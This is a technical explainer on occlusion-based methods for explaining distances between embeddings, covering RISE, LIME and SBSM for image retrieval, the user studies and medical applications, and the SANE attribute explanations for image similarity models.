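# Explaining distances between embeddings by masking inputs

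## How hiding parts of an input can explain a distance

Occlusion is a way of explaining a machine learning model's output by hiding part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. Computer vision researchers first used it on classifiers, which score each of a fixed list of labels, to find out which part of a photograph a label depended on. Other systems, such as image search engines and face verification systems, turn each item into a vector, or embedding, and treat two items as similar when their vectors are close together. Since 2019, several groups have adapted occlusion to these systems by measuring changes in the distance between two embeddings. The result is usually an attribution map, a heat map that scores every part of one item to show which parts bring it closer to another item and which move it away.

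### Embeddings and distances

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers that a trained network computes from an input. CLIP, a common example of such a network, has one encoder for images and another for text. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (Meijer and Bos, 2025) studies a version in which both encoders produce 512 numbers, so a photograph of a bee and the caption "a bee" become points in the same space. An embedding's meaning lies in its position relative to other embeddings.

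The most common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors e and r:

cos(e, r) = (e · r) / (‖e‖ ‖r‖)

Here e · r is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖e‖ is the length of e. Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and cosine distance is one minus it. Euclidean distance, ‖e − r‖, is the length of the straight line between the two points. Unlike cosine distance, it depends on the lengths of the vectors, so the two measures can rank neighbours differently. If an encoder scales every vector to length 1, the squared Euclidean distance equals 2(1 − cos), and both measures give the same ranking.

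Meijer and Bos had reason to prefer cosine because the "embedding" in part of their work was the list of 1,000 class probabilities from an image classifier. Such a list makes a short vector when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes, so Euclidean distances shrink whenever the classifier is uncertain, regardless of what the picture shows. But in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed mathematically that cosine similarity can take arbitrary values in certain linear models, and that in some of them the values are not even unique. An occlusion map explains whatever number the measure returns, so the map can look sensible even when that number is arbitrary.

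Comparing two vectors coordinate by coordinate mostly fails to explain the distance between them, because an individual coordinate need not represent anything. Rotating every vector in the space by the same matrix Q changes the coordinates but preserves every angle and distance, since (Qe) · (Qr) = e · r. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) proves that, in predictive models that learn embeddings, a rotation also leaves all predictions the same if the layer that makes the prediction is changed to compensate.

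Experiments on text encoders support the same conclusion. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, tested six encoders on 26 retrieval and classification tasks and found that deleting a random half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10 per cent. They also deleted dimensions one at a time. In E5-large, which has 1,024 dimensions, each deletion changed the average classification score of about 0.714 by less than 0.001, and 430 of the deletions raised it.

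The space still has structure. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, compared CLIP's embeddings of ordinary photographs with its embeddings of white noise. Only the photograph embeddings favoured certain directions, and the group could then rotate the axes to line up with those directions and describe them. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, found such axes with a statistical technique called independent component analysis and interpreted cosine similarity as a sum of contributions, one from each axis. Other researchers build readable dimensions from the start. In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026), each dimension holds the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, so readers can see which answers differ between two texts. Opitz,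 Möller and colleagues (2025), in the primer *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, judge that question-based embeddings do not yet seem to match ordinary ones in performance.

These approaches describe a similarity through properties of the whole item. Occlusion instead points to specific parts, such as the wing of the bee or the third word of the sentence, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

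### Occlusion for classifiers

The standard early example is *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), which tested whether an image classifier had located the object in a photograph or was relying on the surroundings. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the photograph with a grey square, recorded the network's probability for the correct label, and repeated this with the square at different positions across the whole image. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label if the ball was still visible.

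To turn such runs into a map, let f(I) be the class score of the full image and f(Iₖ) the score with square k in place. Squares usually overlap, so a pixel takes the average drop over all the squares that cover it, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) describe in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*:

score(p) = average of f(I) − f(Iₖ) over all squares k that cover p

A positive score means that hiding the pixel's neighbourhood lowered the class score, so the neighbourhood is evidence for the class. In an appendix to *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju and colleagues (2016) suggest that negative scores may mark objects of other, confusing classes. They also compare squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and choose 35 as a fair compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

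Moving a single square across an image can miss parts that matter. If a photograph shows two dogs and the square covers one, the other still supports the label "dog", so both may score near zero even though the label depends entirely on them. A method has to hide several parts at once to detect this.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), does so by fitting a simple model to the complicated one. It divides an image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, or a text into words. It then switches random subsets of them off, greying out the superpixels or dropping the words, and records the classifier's score f(z) for each altered copy z. Write z′ for the list of ones and zeros that tells which parts remain. LIME looks for weights w that make the linear sum w · z′ track the scores, by minimising

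Σ π(z) (f(z) − w · z′)²

where π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. A limit on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result readable, and the weight of each part is its score. Ribeiro and colleagues named two limits. If the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the original, no set of weights may describe it well. And some behaviour has no location: a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to a tint, and the presence or absence of superpixels cannot express that.

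RISE drops the linear model and averages. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel λ as the expected class score over random masks, given that the mask keeps that pixel:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

M is a random mask with the value 1 where it keeps a pixel and 0 where it hides one, and ⊙ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel. The condition M(λ) = 1 discards every mask that hides λ. Writing out the expectation, one can replace the condition by a factor M(λ), which is zero for exactly those masks, and divide by the probability of keeping λ. Nobody can run all possible masks, so RISE draws N of them and estimates

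S(λ) ≈ 1 / (N · E[M]) × Σᵢ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) · Mᵢ(λ)

The map is thus a sum of masks, each weighted by the class score of the masked image. If masks that keep the dog's face tend to produce high scores for "dog", the face gets high values in the map. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of such methods, equivalently describes a pixel's score as the mean prediction when that pixel is present.

Masking each pixel independently would give far too many possible masks to sample, and such fine-grained masks can also make a network's scores vary erratically. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore started with small grids of 7 by 7 cells, kept each cell with probability one half, enlarged each grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifted it by a random amount. They used 4,000 masks per image for the network VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50. In one example, ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph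 of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

### Replacing the class score with a distance

Zeiler and Fergus had already looked at vectors as well as labels. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera, hid the same part of the face in each, and computed how the network's internal feature vectors changed. Then they counted how often the signs of these changes disagreed between dogs. In the fifth layer the disagreement score was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for randomly placed patches. Hiding an eye moved the vector in a fairly consistent direction. By the seventh layer the scores were nearly the same, at 0.068 to 0.069 for the face parts and 0.073 for random patches. Five dogs are a small sample, but the experiment already used the main idea of later work, which is to measure the effect of hiding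 a part as a displacement in vector space.

To explain a distance, one measures that displacement relative to a chosen point. Let F be the encoder, x the item to explain, y the reference, m a mask and b the fill value, which is whatever takes the place of the hidden parts. The class score gives way to

D(m) = d( F(y), F(m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b) )

that is, the distance between the reference and the masked item. Everything else can stay. A sliding square, a LIME fit or a set of RISE masks only needs one number for each masked copy, and D(m) is one number.

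Explaining a distance leaves more choices to the user than explaining a classifier, which comes with a list of labels. The user first chooses the reference, which determines what the map shows. A photograph with a dog and a car should give one map when compared with a picture of a dog and another when compared with a picture of a car. Because the reference enters only as a vector, it can be another kind of item, such as a caption, or a set of items if the user averages their vectors or distances. The user also chooses which of the two items to mask, since finding the parts of a bee that resemble a fly is different from finding the parts of a fly that resemble a bee. The remaining choices are the distance d, the units to hide (squares, superpixels, words), and the fill value, which can alter the map because the encoder can respond to a black patch itself.

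An explanation still depends on these choices when they are left at their defaults. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and they want researchers to report their assumptions along with their heat maps.

Opitz and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Similarity arises from the interaction of two inputs, since the dot product multiplies one embedding by the other. They therefore argue that scores for single parts (first-order attributions) are not enough, and that an explanation needs scores for pairs of parts, one from each input (second-order attributions). A one-sided map may indeed show that the bee's wings bring it closer to the fly without showing which part of the fly they match. But once the reference is fixed, D(m) is a function of one input, so we can still ask which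 parts of that input it depends on. That may be enough for an image search user who wants to know why a photograph came up.

### A worked example

A small invented example illustrates these choices. An image has three regions, and the encoder sums their contributions to produce a two-dimensional embedding. Region A contributes (3, 0), region B contributes (0, 2) and region C contributes nothing. The reference embedding is (1, 0), and hiding a region sets its contribution to zero.

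| Hidden | Embedding | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (3, 2) | 0.832 | 2.83 |
| A | (0, 2) | 0 | 2.24 |
| B | (3, 0) | 1 | 2.00 |
| C | (3, 2) | 0.832 | 2.83 |
| A and B | (0, 0) | undefined | 1.00 |

With cosine similarity, hiding A lowers the similarity from 0.832 to 0, so the map would show A at 0.832 − 0 = 0.832. A is a similarity region, a part whose presence brings the item closer to the reference. Hiding B raises the similarity to its maximum of 1, so B is a dissimilarity region and the map would show it at 0.832 − 1 = −0.168. Hiding C has no effect, so the map would show it at 0.

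Those effects sum to 0.664, although the similarity is 0.832. Cosine divides by the length of the vector, so B's effect on the similarity depends on whether A is present, and effects measured one at a time need not add up to the whole. The map therefore does not divide the similarity into shares. Shapley values, which average a part's effect over every order of removal, do give shares that add up, but they require many more model runs.

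Under Euclidean distance, A becomes a dissimilarity region, because hiding it shortens the distance from 2.83 to 2.24. A points in the same direction as the reference but has length 3 instead of 1, and Euclidean distance penalises the extra length. B is a dissimilarity region on both measures. Scaling every vector to length 1 first changes the Euclidean distances to 0.58 for the full image, 1.41 without A and 0 without B, which makes A a similarity region again. Two maps of the same image, made with the same encoder and reference, can therefore show a region in opposite colours because only one analyst normalised the vectors.

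The explanation depends just as much on the reference. The full image has a cosine similarity of 0.555 with the reference (0, 1). Hiding A now raises the similarity to 1 and hiding B lowers it to 0, so A and B swap roles.

The last row of the table shows a problem with heavy masking. With A and B both hidden, the embedding is the zero vector, so its cosine with any other vector is undefined. Its Euclidean distance to the reference is 1.00, the smallest in the table, even though the image has nothing informative left in it. A real encoder will seldom return exactly zero for a blank image, but the position of the vector it does return affects the result for every heavily masked copy.

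The example also shows how to read a RISE map of a similarity. Suppose each region is kept with probability one half, and the undefined cosine counts as 0. The mean similarity is 0.916 over the masks that keep A, 0.416 over those that keep B, and 0.458 over those that keep C. C has no effect on the similarity, yet its score is positive and equals the mean over all masks. The overall mean is therefore the useful zero point in such a map, with A above it and B below. With real encoders, the distances of different masked copies can be so close together that the weights hardly separate the copies, which is why Meijer and Bos replaced weighting with ranking.

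### Testing a map

No one knows the correct map for a real network, so researchers test maps indirectly. The deletion and insertion tests of Petsiuk and colleagues check whether the parts that a map ranks highly affect the output. The deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of their score, highest first, and records the class probability after each step. If the map is good, the probability falls sharply early on, so the area under the probability curve is small. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. For a good map, the probability should rise early and the area should be large.

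On ResNet50, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion, where lower is better, against 0.122 for LIME and 0.142 for a sliding square. For insertion, where higher is better, the scores were 0.727, 0.694 and 0.662. Some of RISE's advantage may come from running the model more times. It used 8,000 masks per image, while LIME used 1,000 samples, and a 64-pixel square moving in steps of 8 pixels across a 224-pixel image has only 441 positions.

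Both tests remain in use. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use them to compare current methods in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, but note that a ranking built one region at a time can miss regions that matter only in combination. Li and colleagues warn that half-deleted images are unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change sharply even when the removed pixels were unimportant.

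For a distance, the curve tracks D instead of a class probability, and the map's two signs give two deletion orders to test. Deleting the strongest similarity regions first should move the item away from the reference, and deleting the strongest dissimilarity regions first should move it closer. In the example above, a cosine map passes both tests because removing A lowers the similarity from 0.832 to 0 and removing B raises it to 1.

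The parameter randomisation test checks whether the map depends on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones and computed the map again. In the cascading form of the test, they randomised the layers one after another from the output down to the input, keeping the earlier changes. In the independent form, they randomised only one layer at a time. They then compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation among other measures. If the map stays the same after the weights are randomised, it cannot be explaining what the model learned.

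Some popular methods failed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which traces positive signals backwards through the network, barely changed however many layers the group randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible in the map after the group randomised several blocks of layers, but the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero when the group took the signs of the scores into account. In a map of a distance, the sign separates similarity regions from dissimilarity regions, so a comparison by eye, or one that uses only absolute values, could miss errors in the signs, the failure that matters most.

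Passing the randomisation test is weaker evidence than failing it. An occlusion map is computed entirely from the model's outputs, so we would expect random weights to change it, and a map that changes completely can still be a poor account of the trained model. The result also depends on the data. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on tasks built so that each image contained several objects but only one determined the label, and Guided Backpropagation passed on those tasks.

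## Sliding a block over a search result to explain image retrieval

In content-based image retrieval, a user submits a photograph and the search engine returns the photographs in its archive whose embeddings are closest to it. The ranking doesn't show why each result matched. If the query and the top results all show a dog and a car mirror, the match could come from the dog, the mirror or the background. In *Explainability for Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Dong, Collins and Hoogs (2019) addressed this by sliding a block over each search result and remeasuring its distance to the query at each position. They called the resulting heat maps Similarity Based Saliency Maps (SBSM).

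### Scoring the blocks

The query Q is the reference and stays intact. The retrieved image A is the explained item, and a mask mᵢ blacks out one square block of it. With F as the encoder and d as whatever distance the search engine uses, the method compares two numbers:

D = d( F(Q), F(A) )

Dᵢ′ = d( F(Q), F(A ⊙ mᵢ) )

If hiding the block pushes the result away from the query, Dᵢ′ is larger than D, and the block receives the difference as its credit. If the distance shrinks or stays the same, the block receives zero. As in occlusion for classifiers, a pixel p takes the average over all the blocks that cover it:

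SBSM(p) = Σᵢ max(Dᵢ′ − D, 0) · (1 − mᵢ(p)) / Σᵢ (1 − mᵢ(p))

The factor 1 − mᵢ(p) is 1 for blocks that cover p and 0 for all others. In their user study, Dong and colleagues used blocks of 20 × 20 pixels and moved them 4 pixels at a time. A 224 × 224 pixel image then has 52 block positions along each side, so one map takes 2,704 runs of the encoder. A pixel near the centre lies under 25 blocks and a corner pixel under one. Dividing by the number of blocks that cover each pixel stops the centre from looking important merely because more blocks pass over it.

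The method needs no labels and works with any distance, but setting negative differences to zero discards every dissimilarity region. In the three-region example above, with cosine distance, SBSM scores A, B and C at 0.832, 0 and 0, so B, which increases the distance, looks the same as C, which has no effect. With Euclidean distance and unscaled vectors, hiding any one of the regions leaves the distance the same or makes it shorter, so the whole map is blank. A user who wants to know why a photograph ranks fortieth instead of first needs the discarded information. Later work on face verification keeps both positive and negative differences.

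SBSM clips each block's difference before averaging, so decreases in distance don't cancel increases. Suppose ten blocks cover a pixel, and five of them raise the distance by 0.02 while the other five lower it by 0.02. The average change is zero, but the pixel's score is 0.01. Small fluctuations therefore leave a faint positive score even where the image content makes no difference, so a faint score in the background is not evidence that the background matters.

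### The 2019 user study

Dong and colleagues built the maps into SMQTK, an open-source search tool from the software company Kitware, where all three worked. Users can mark results as relevant or not relevant. The tool then trains a small classifier, a support vector machine, on these marks and ranks the results again. The group expected users to give better feedback if they could see what the search engine was responding to.

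They drew 12 query photographs at random from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. Each photograph contained exactly two kinds of object, and they made one the target. They took embeddings from the last pooling layer of ResNet50 and compared them by histogram intersection, which adds up the smaller of the two vectors' values in each coordinate, so a larger total means a closer match. For each target, three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, searched with maps and three without. In each of two rounds, every worker had to mark all of the top 20 results and then rate, on a five-point scale, their confidence that the system had matched the correct object. Accuracy was the share of the top 50 results that contained the target.

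Feedback improved accuracy with or without maps. Workers with maps ended with higher accuracy than those without on six of the 12 targets, but mostly with lower accuracy and lower confidence on the other six. Maps helped with broccoli, for example, which appeared in 36 per cent of the top 50 results of the first search. After two rounds of feedback, it appeared in 52 per cent (26 photographs) with maps and 44 per cent (22 photographs) without. In the broccoli results that Dong and colleagues print, the map covers the vegetable in all but one.

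The group hypothesizes that the failures occurred because the map often highlighted something other than the target. A worker who saw this probably marked the photograph as not relevant, even if it contained the target, because the study required a mark for every result. Workers without maps looked for the object and marked the photograph as relevant when they found it. If this is right, the maps correctly showed that the background or another object largely determined the distance, but did harm because workers then rejected useful training examples.

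An even split over 12 targets is also what one would expect if the maps had no effect, and with three workers per condition, one careless worker could decide the outcome for a target. Dong and colleagues put more weight on the finding that confidence and accuracy tended to rise and fall together, which they take as a sign that the maps connect what the user perceives with the features that drive the search. But this correlation would probably appear even if the maps were useless, because a worker who sees many correct results has good reason to feel confident. The maps also do not explain the order of the results after the first round of feedback, because a support vector machine then determines that order, while SBSM explains the distance to the query.

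### A larger study of whether the maps help

Two years later, a Kitware team that included all three of the original researchers ran a much larger test. In *Explainable, Interactive Content-Based Image Retrieval*, Vasu, Hu and colleagues (2021) argued that an explanation should be judged by whether it helps people do a task better. They had 476 Mechanical Turk workers each do two searches in an archive of about 123,000 COCO photographs, one with maps and one without, in random order. The two searches were for different kinds of object, so that workers couldn't carry over what they had learned about a target. In each search, workers had to find at least 12 more photographs of the object in the query. The team chose 160 query photographs covering 24 kinds of object, after a pilot suggested that maps help most in scenes with many different things.

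The team reports only a modest overall benefit and focuses on two overlapping groups of 12 object types each. The "cluttered" types usually appear alongside many other kinds of object, and the "small" types take up the least area.

| Average per query | Cluttered, with maps | Cluttered, without | Small, with maps | Small, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photographs found | 18.9 | 17.7 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
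| Results marked | 39.6 | 37.9 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| Time in seconds | 589.1 | 440.9 | 625.7 | 491.2 |

Vasu and colleagues measured the gain as 6.5 per cent for cluttered types and 3.9 per cent for small ones. To see how easily chance could produce such gains, they shuffled the labels "with maps" and "without maps" 10,000 times and recalculated the difference. The p-values were 0.09 for cluttered types and 0.18 for small ones. Only the first is below the team's threshold of 0.1, and neither is below the more usual 0.05.

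Nearly all of the gain comes from the six object types that are both cluttered and small: books, chairs, forks, knives, spoons and wine glasses. Workers with maps found about 9 per cent more photographs of these. The gain was 1 per cent for large cluttered objects, such as ovens and sinks, and there was none for uncluttered objects of either size. This makes sense, because a map helps most when a photograph contains many things that could have caused the match and the target is hard to spot. But the pattern comes from six object types, and it needs to be tested on types that nobody selected in advance.

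In cluttered scenes, workers with maps took about a third longer and found 1.9 photographs per minute, compared with 2.4 for workers without maps. Some drop in the rate is expected as workers find more photographs, because they find the easy ones first. But workers with maps also marked more results, so the additional photographs may have come from the extra time and feedback rather than from the maps themselves. Giving both groups the same number of minutes could separate these explanations.

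In the questionnaires, 83 per cent of workers agreed at least slightly that the maps helped them understand how the system "thinks", and 60 per cent that the maps improved their feedback. But 58 per cent agreed that they would prefer to do the task with the maps, and 60 per cent that they would prefer to do it without them. Many workers seem to have agreed with whatever statement they read, so the favourable answers are weaker evidence that the maps helped.

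### Chest X-rays and skin lesions

Retrieval could also be useful in medicine. Kitware's conference announcement *WACV 2022* (2022) gives the example of a doctor searching a large unlabelled archive for cases similar to the chest X-ray of a patient with COVID-19. In *X-MIR*, Hu, Vasu and Hoogs (2022) tested SBSM on this problem and on photographs of skin lesions, and compared it with maps based on attention and maps based on activation mapping. Activation mapping requires the network's internal feature maps, so unlike occlusion it cannot explain a system that returns only embeddings.

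The networks had learned to place images with the same diagnosis close together. According to the survey *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), the X-ray training set had only about 500 COVID-19 images among 14,000. The supplement to the paper, *X-MIRAD* (2022), lists balanced test sets, with 100 X-rays each of healthy lungs, pneumonia and COVID-19, and 90 images each of moles, keratosis and melanoma. Each test image served once as the query, with all the others as the archive, and a result counted as correct if it had the query's diagnosis.

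Hu and colleagues wanted to compare the maps by numbers as well as by eye, so they adapted the deletion and insertion tests to retrieval. *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification* (2022) reports that they altered the retrieved image step by step and tracked its cosine similarity to the query. The deletion test suits SBSM, which also gets its scores by removing parts and measuring the change. But the version of the test that starts with the strongest dissimilarity regions cannot be used on SBSM, because SBSM gives all those regions a score of zero, so there is no order in which to delete them.

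The attention and activation maps were nearly equivalent, so the supplement prints only the activation maps. It also shows occlusion and activation maps from networks with random weights, as the parameter randomisation test requires. Hu and colleagues conclude that the maps help reveal which image features the networks use to measure similarity, and that they could aid clinicians. The retrieval scores provide little evidence on the second point, because two X-rays can share a diagnosis and still match for a medically irrelevant reason, such as a marking at the edge of the film. A map could expose such a match, since the hot region would lie outside the lungs. When the hot region lies inside the lungs, a radiologist still has to decide whether it shows signs of disease.

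### The method in current software

SBSM is now part of XAITK-Saliency, an open-source toolkit for explaining image classification, image similarity, object detection and reinforcement learning. Its *SBSMStack* component slides a block of 50 × 50 pixels in steps of 20 pixels by default, which takes far fewer encoder runs than the 2019 settings but gives a coarser map. The default distance is Euclidean, so anyone explaining a search engine that ranks by cosine has to change it, or the map will be based on a different measure from the one that produced the ranking. The toolkit accepts 23 distances, but not histogram intersection, which both the 2019 study and SMQTK's classifier used.

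The toolkit's terms can mislead, because XAITK's *Implementations* uses "reference image" for the image that the software masks (the explained item here) and "query image" for the image that the masked one stays close to or moves away from. The same documentation allows scores from −1 to 1, with negative values for regions that make the images less similar, but in practice the negative map is empty. XAITK's tutorial *Similarity-based Saliency Map (SBSM) Generation*, which compares a photograph of a cat and a dog with a photograph of a dog, explains that the original method keeps only positive influence. An empty negative map therefore does not mean that no region makes the images less similar.

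All four maps in the tutorial have a maximum of exactly 1, which suggests that the software rescales each map by its own highest value. If so, the hottest region of a very weak match looks as hot as that of a strong one, so colours are not comparable between results. The tutorial fills the block with the average colour of the encoder's training images instead of black.

The block's positions are not random, so two runs on the same pair of images give the same map if the encoder and settings are fixed. XAITK's *Similarity Based Saliency Maps* lists this as a limitation, but it is an advantage over random masks for someone who has to document a decision. Users who want to hide several regions at once can use the toolkit's random grids or RISE masks instead, though the maps may then differ between runs.

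## Matching clothes and animals by masking one image or both

SBSM hides parts of the search result and leaves the query intact, but a similarity score depends on both images, so one could also hide parts of both. In *Why do These Match?*, Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019) compared masking one image with masking both. They also introduced SANE (Salient Attributes for Network Explanation), which adds a word such as "golden" to the heat map. They describe their work as the first quantitative study of explanations for image similarity models. Dong and colleagues had measured how well people searched with maps, but not how well the maps matched the model's behaviour.

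The study explains two models, both of which compare images by cosine similarity. One scores how well two fashion items go together, so a dress and a pair of shoes can match closely without looking alike. Its photographs come from Polyvore Outfits, which has 365,054 product images. The other learned to place images of the same kind of animal close together, using Animals with Attributes 2, which has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The researchers kept ten of these kinds for testing.

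### Fixing or masking the reference

With a fixed reference, as in SBSM, each masked copy of the explained image needs one run of the model. Masking both images takes more runs, because N masked copies of the explained image and M masked copies of the reference give N × M similarities, each needing its own run. To limit the runs, Plummer and colleagues used far fewer masks for the reference. With RISE, they used 2,000 masks for the explained image and 30 for the reference, or 60,000 combinations, and a map took 5.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

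Masking both images can also give contradictory results. Plummer and colleagues imagine two garments that the model treats as similar if both have a special button or if neither does. Hiding the button in one image lowers the similarity, but hiding it in both restores the original similarity.

Suppose the similarity is 0.9 when both images show the button or both hide it, and 0.4 when only one shows it. With a fixed reference that shows the button, hiding the button in the explained image lowers the similarity from 0.9 to 0.4, so the map marks it as important. If masks also hide the reference's button half the time, the average similarity is 0.65 whether or not the explained image shows its button. The map then gives the button no weight, even though the match depends on it.

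A little algebra explains why averaging loses this information. Let eᵢ be the embedding of masked copy i of the explained image, and rⱼ the embedding of masked copy j of the reference. The average similarity of copy i to all the masked references is

(1/M) Σⱼ cos(eᵢ, rⱼ) = (eᵢ / ‖eᵢ‖) · r̄, where r̄ = (1/M) Σⱼ rⱼ / ‖rⱼ‖

The vector r̄ is the same for every copy i, so a map built from these averages is still a fixed-reference map. Its reference is an average of damaged copies instead of the real image. To find which part of one image matches which part of the other, a method has to keep the individual combinations. Later methods do this by fitting a regression to masks of both inputs.

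The algebra also weakens the objection about computation. When a model encodes each image separately, N + M encoder runs supply all the embeddings, and the N × M similarities are then dot products, which take little computation. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses this shortcut for images and captions. For the RISE settings above, it would mean 2,030 encoder runs. A system that returns only a similarity score still needs a run for every combination, or for a sample of them. *Axiomatic Explanations for Visual Search, Retrieval, and Similarity Learning* (2021) extends SBSM to pairs of masks in this way.

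Fixing the reference also has a drawback, because a different reference can change the map even when the similarity stays the same. *Self-learn to Explain Siamese Networks Robustly* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) shows this for gradient maps, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input. In a simple network with weights θ, the gradient map of the explained item x is proportional to θθᵀy, where y is the reference. One can alter y so that the similarity stays the same while the map moves towards a pattern chosen in advance. Occlusion has the same problem in such a network, since hiding feature k changes the dot product of the embeddings by xₖ(θθᵀy)ₖ, and these terms can shift while their sum stays constant. Comparing the item with several similar references would show which parts of the map depend on the choice of reference.

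### Four ways to make the map

Plummer and colleagues tested four methods (a sliding window, LIME, RISE and a learned mask) on 20,000 pairs of images from each collection, half of them labelled as similar. The sliding window hid about 12 per cent of the image at each of 625 positions, and LIME used 1,000 random combinations of superpixels. The learned mask starts from a 14 × 14 grid and uses gradients to search for a small region that strongly affects the score, so it needs access to the model's internals, unlike the other three methods.

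For the deletion and insertion tests, the group changed 1 per cent of the pixels at a time and rescaled each pair's similarity to run from 0 to 1. The table gives the areas under the curves, multiplied by 100 (higher is better for insertion, lower for deletion).

| Method | Images masked | Fashion, insertion | Fashion, deletion | Animals, insertion | Animals, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | One | 57.1 | 50.6 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
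| LIME | One | 55.6 | 52.7 | 76.9 | 71.7 |
| Learned mask | One | 56.1 | 51.8 | 72.4 | 75.9 |
| RISE | One | 61.2 | 46.8 | 77.8 | 74.9 |
| Sliding window | Both | 56.6 | 51.1 | 77.6 | 76.5 |
| Learned mask | Both | 55.6 | 52.6 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| RISE | Both | 58.5 | 50.6 | 77.7 | 73.8 |

RISE with a fixed reference is clearly the best on fashion. It used more masks than the sliding window, but Plummer and colleagues found that it still significantly outperformed a sliding window with a similar number of masks.

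The ranking of methods is less clear on animals. RISE has the best insertion score by a small margin, while LIME has the best deletion score. Plummer and colleagues attribute LIME's result to the shape of its superpixels, which can cover a whole part of an animal, so LIME can delete that part at once. In fashion, the important features may lie along edges, such as the cut of a dress, and superpixels represent edges poorly.

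The gap between the insertion and deletion scores roughly measures how much better than random a map ranks pixels. A random ranking would score about the same on both tests, because adding random pixels to a blank image produces the same kinds of half-empty image as deleting them from the original. With a fixed reference, RISE has a gap of 14.4 points on fashion but only 2.9 on animals, where LIME reaches 5.2. The sliding window's gap on animals is zero, and the learned mask's is negative. The animal maps from all these methods seem to capture little of what drives the similarity.

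Plummer and colleagues conclude that a fixed reference generally works better, and suspect that conflicts like the one over the button cause the difference. A fixed reference scores better in all six comparisons on fashion. On animals, however, masking both images scores better in four of the six, and no difference exceeds 1.1 points. The test also favours a fixed reference because it removes pixels only from the explained image, which is the situation a fixed-reference map describes. The results support using a fixed reference, which takes less computation, for mapping one image, but they don't show whether masking both could reveal how the parts of two images correspond.

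### Adding a word to the map

A heat map can highlight the correct region and still explain very little. In one of the study's examples, a necklace matches a ring, and the map highlights the necklace. The user learns nothing from this because the photograph contains nothing else. The shared feature is colour, which a heat map cannot indicate.

SANE therefore pairs the map with an attribute, a descriptive word from a fixed list. The fashion collection has 205 attributes and the animal collection has 85. A separate network, the attribute predictor, learns to recognise them. For each attribute a, it produces a confidence p(a) that the image has the attribute and an activation map nₐ that shows where.

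During training, SANE compares these activation maps with RISE maps, which it makes for each image against up to five similar references. It penalises the predictor unless each RISE map resembles the activation map of at least one of the image's true attributes. This assumes that one of the listed attributes can explain the match. The extra training signal also made the predictor better at predicting attributes, raising its mean average precision from 53.2 to 56.0 on fashion and from 65.1 to 67.2 on animals, so the RISE maps must contain some information about where attributes appear.

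To explain a new pair, SANE ranks the attributes by a weighted sum:

score(a) = φ₁ p(a) + φ₂ cos(m, nₐ) + φ₃ t(a)

Here m is the RISE map for the pair, and t(a), computed with TCAV, measures how much the attribute influences the similarity model in general. Plummer and colleagues chose the weights φ by trying combinations on separate data. The explanation can differ between the two directions. For example, the necklace may match the ring because the necklace is "golden", while the ring matches the necklace because the ring contains "black".

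Only the middle term depends on the reference image. The confidence p(a) depends only on the explained image, and t(a) is the same for every pair. If two attributes occupy the same region, as "golden" and "shiny" would on a necklace, the map barely helps distinguish them, so the choice depends mostly on the other two terms.

To test an explanation, the group "deleted" an attribute by replacing the explained image with images from the collection that lacked the attribute but otherwise resembled the original. They then averaged the change in similarity over five replacements. If the explanation is good, similarity should drop by a large amount.

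| Attribute chosen by | Change on fashion | Change on animals |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | −6.3% | −8.5% |
| TCAV alone | −8.5% | −22.0% |
| SANE without the map or TCAV terms | −9.8% | −3.0% |
| SANE without the TCAV term | −10.9% | −10.7% |
| Full SANE | −11.8% | −24.1% |

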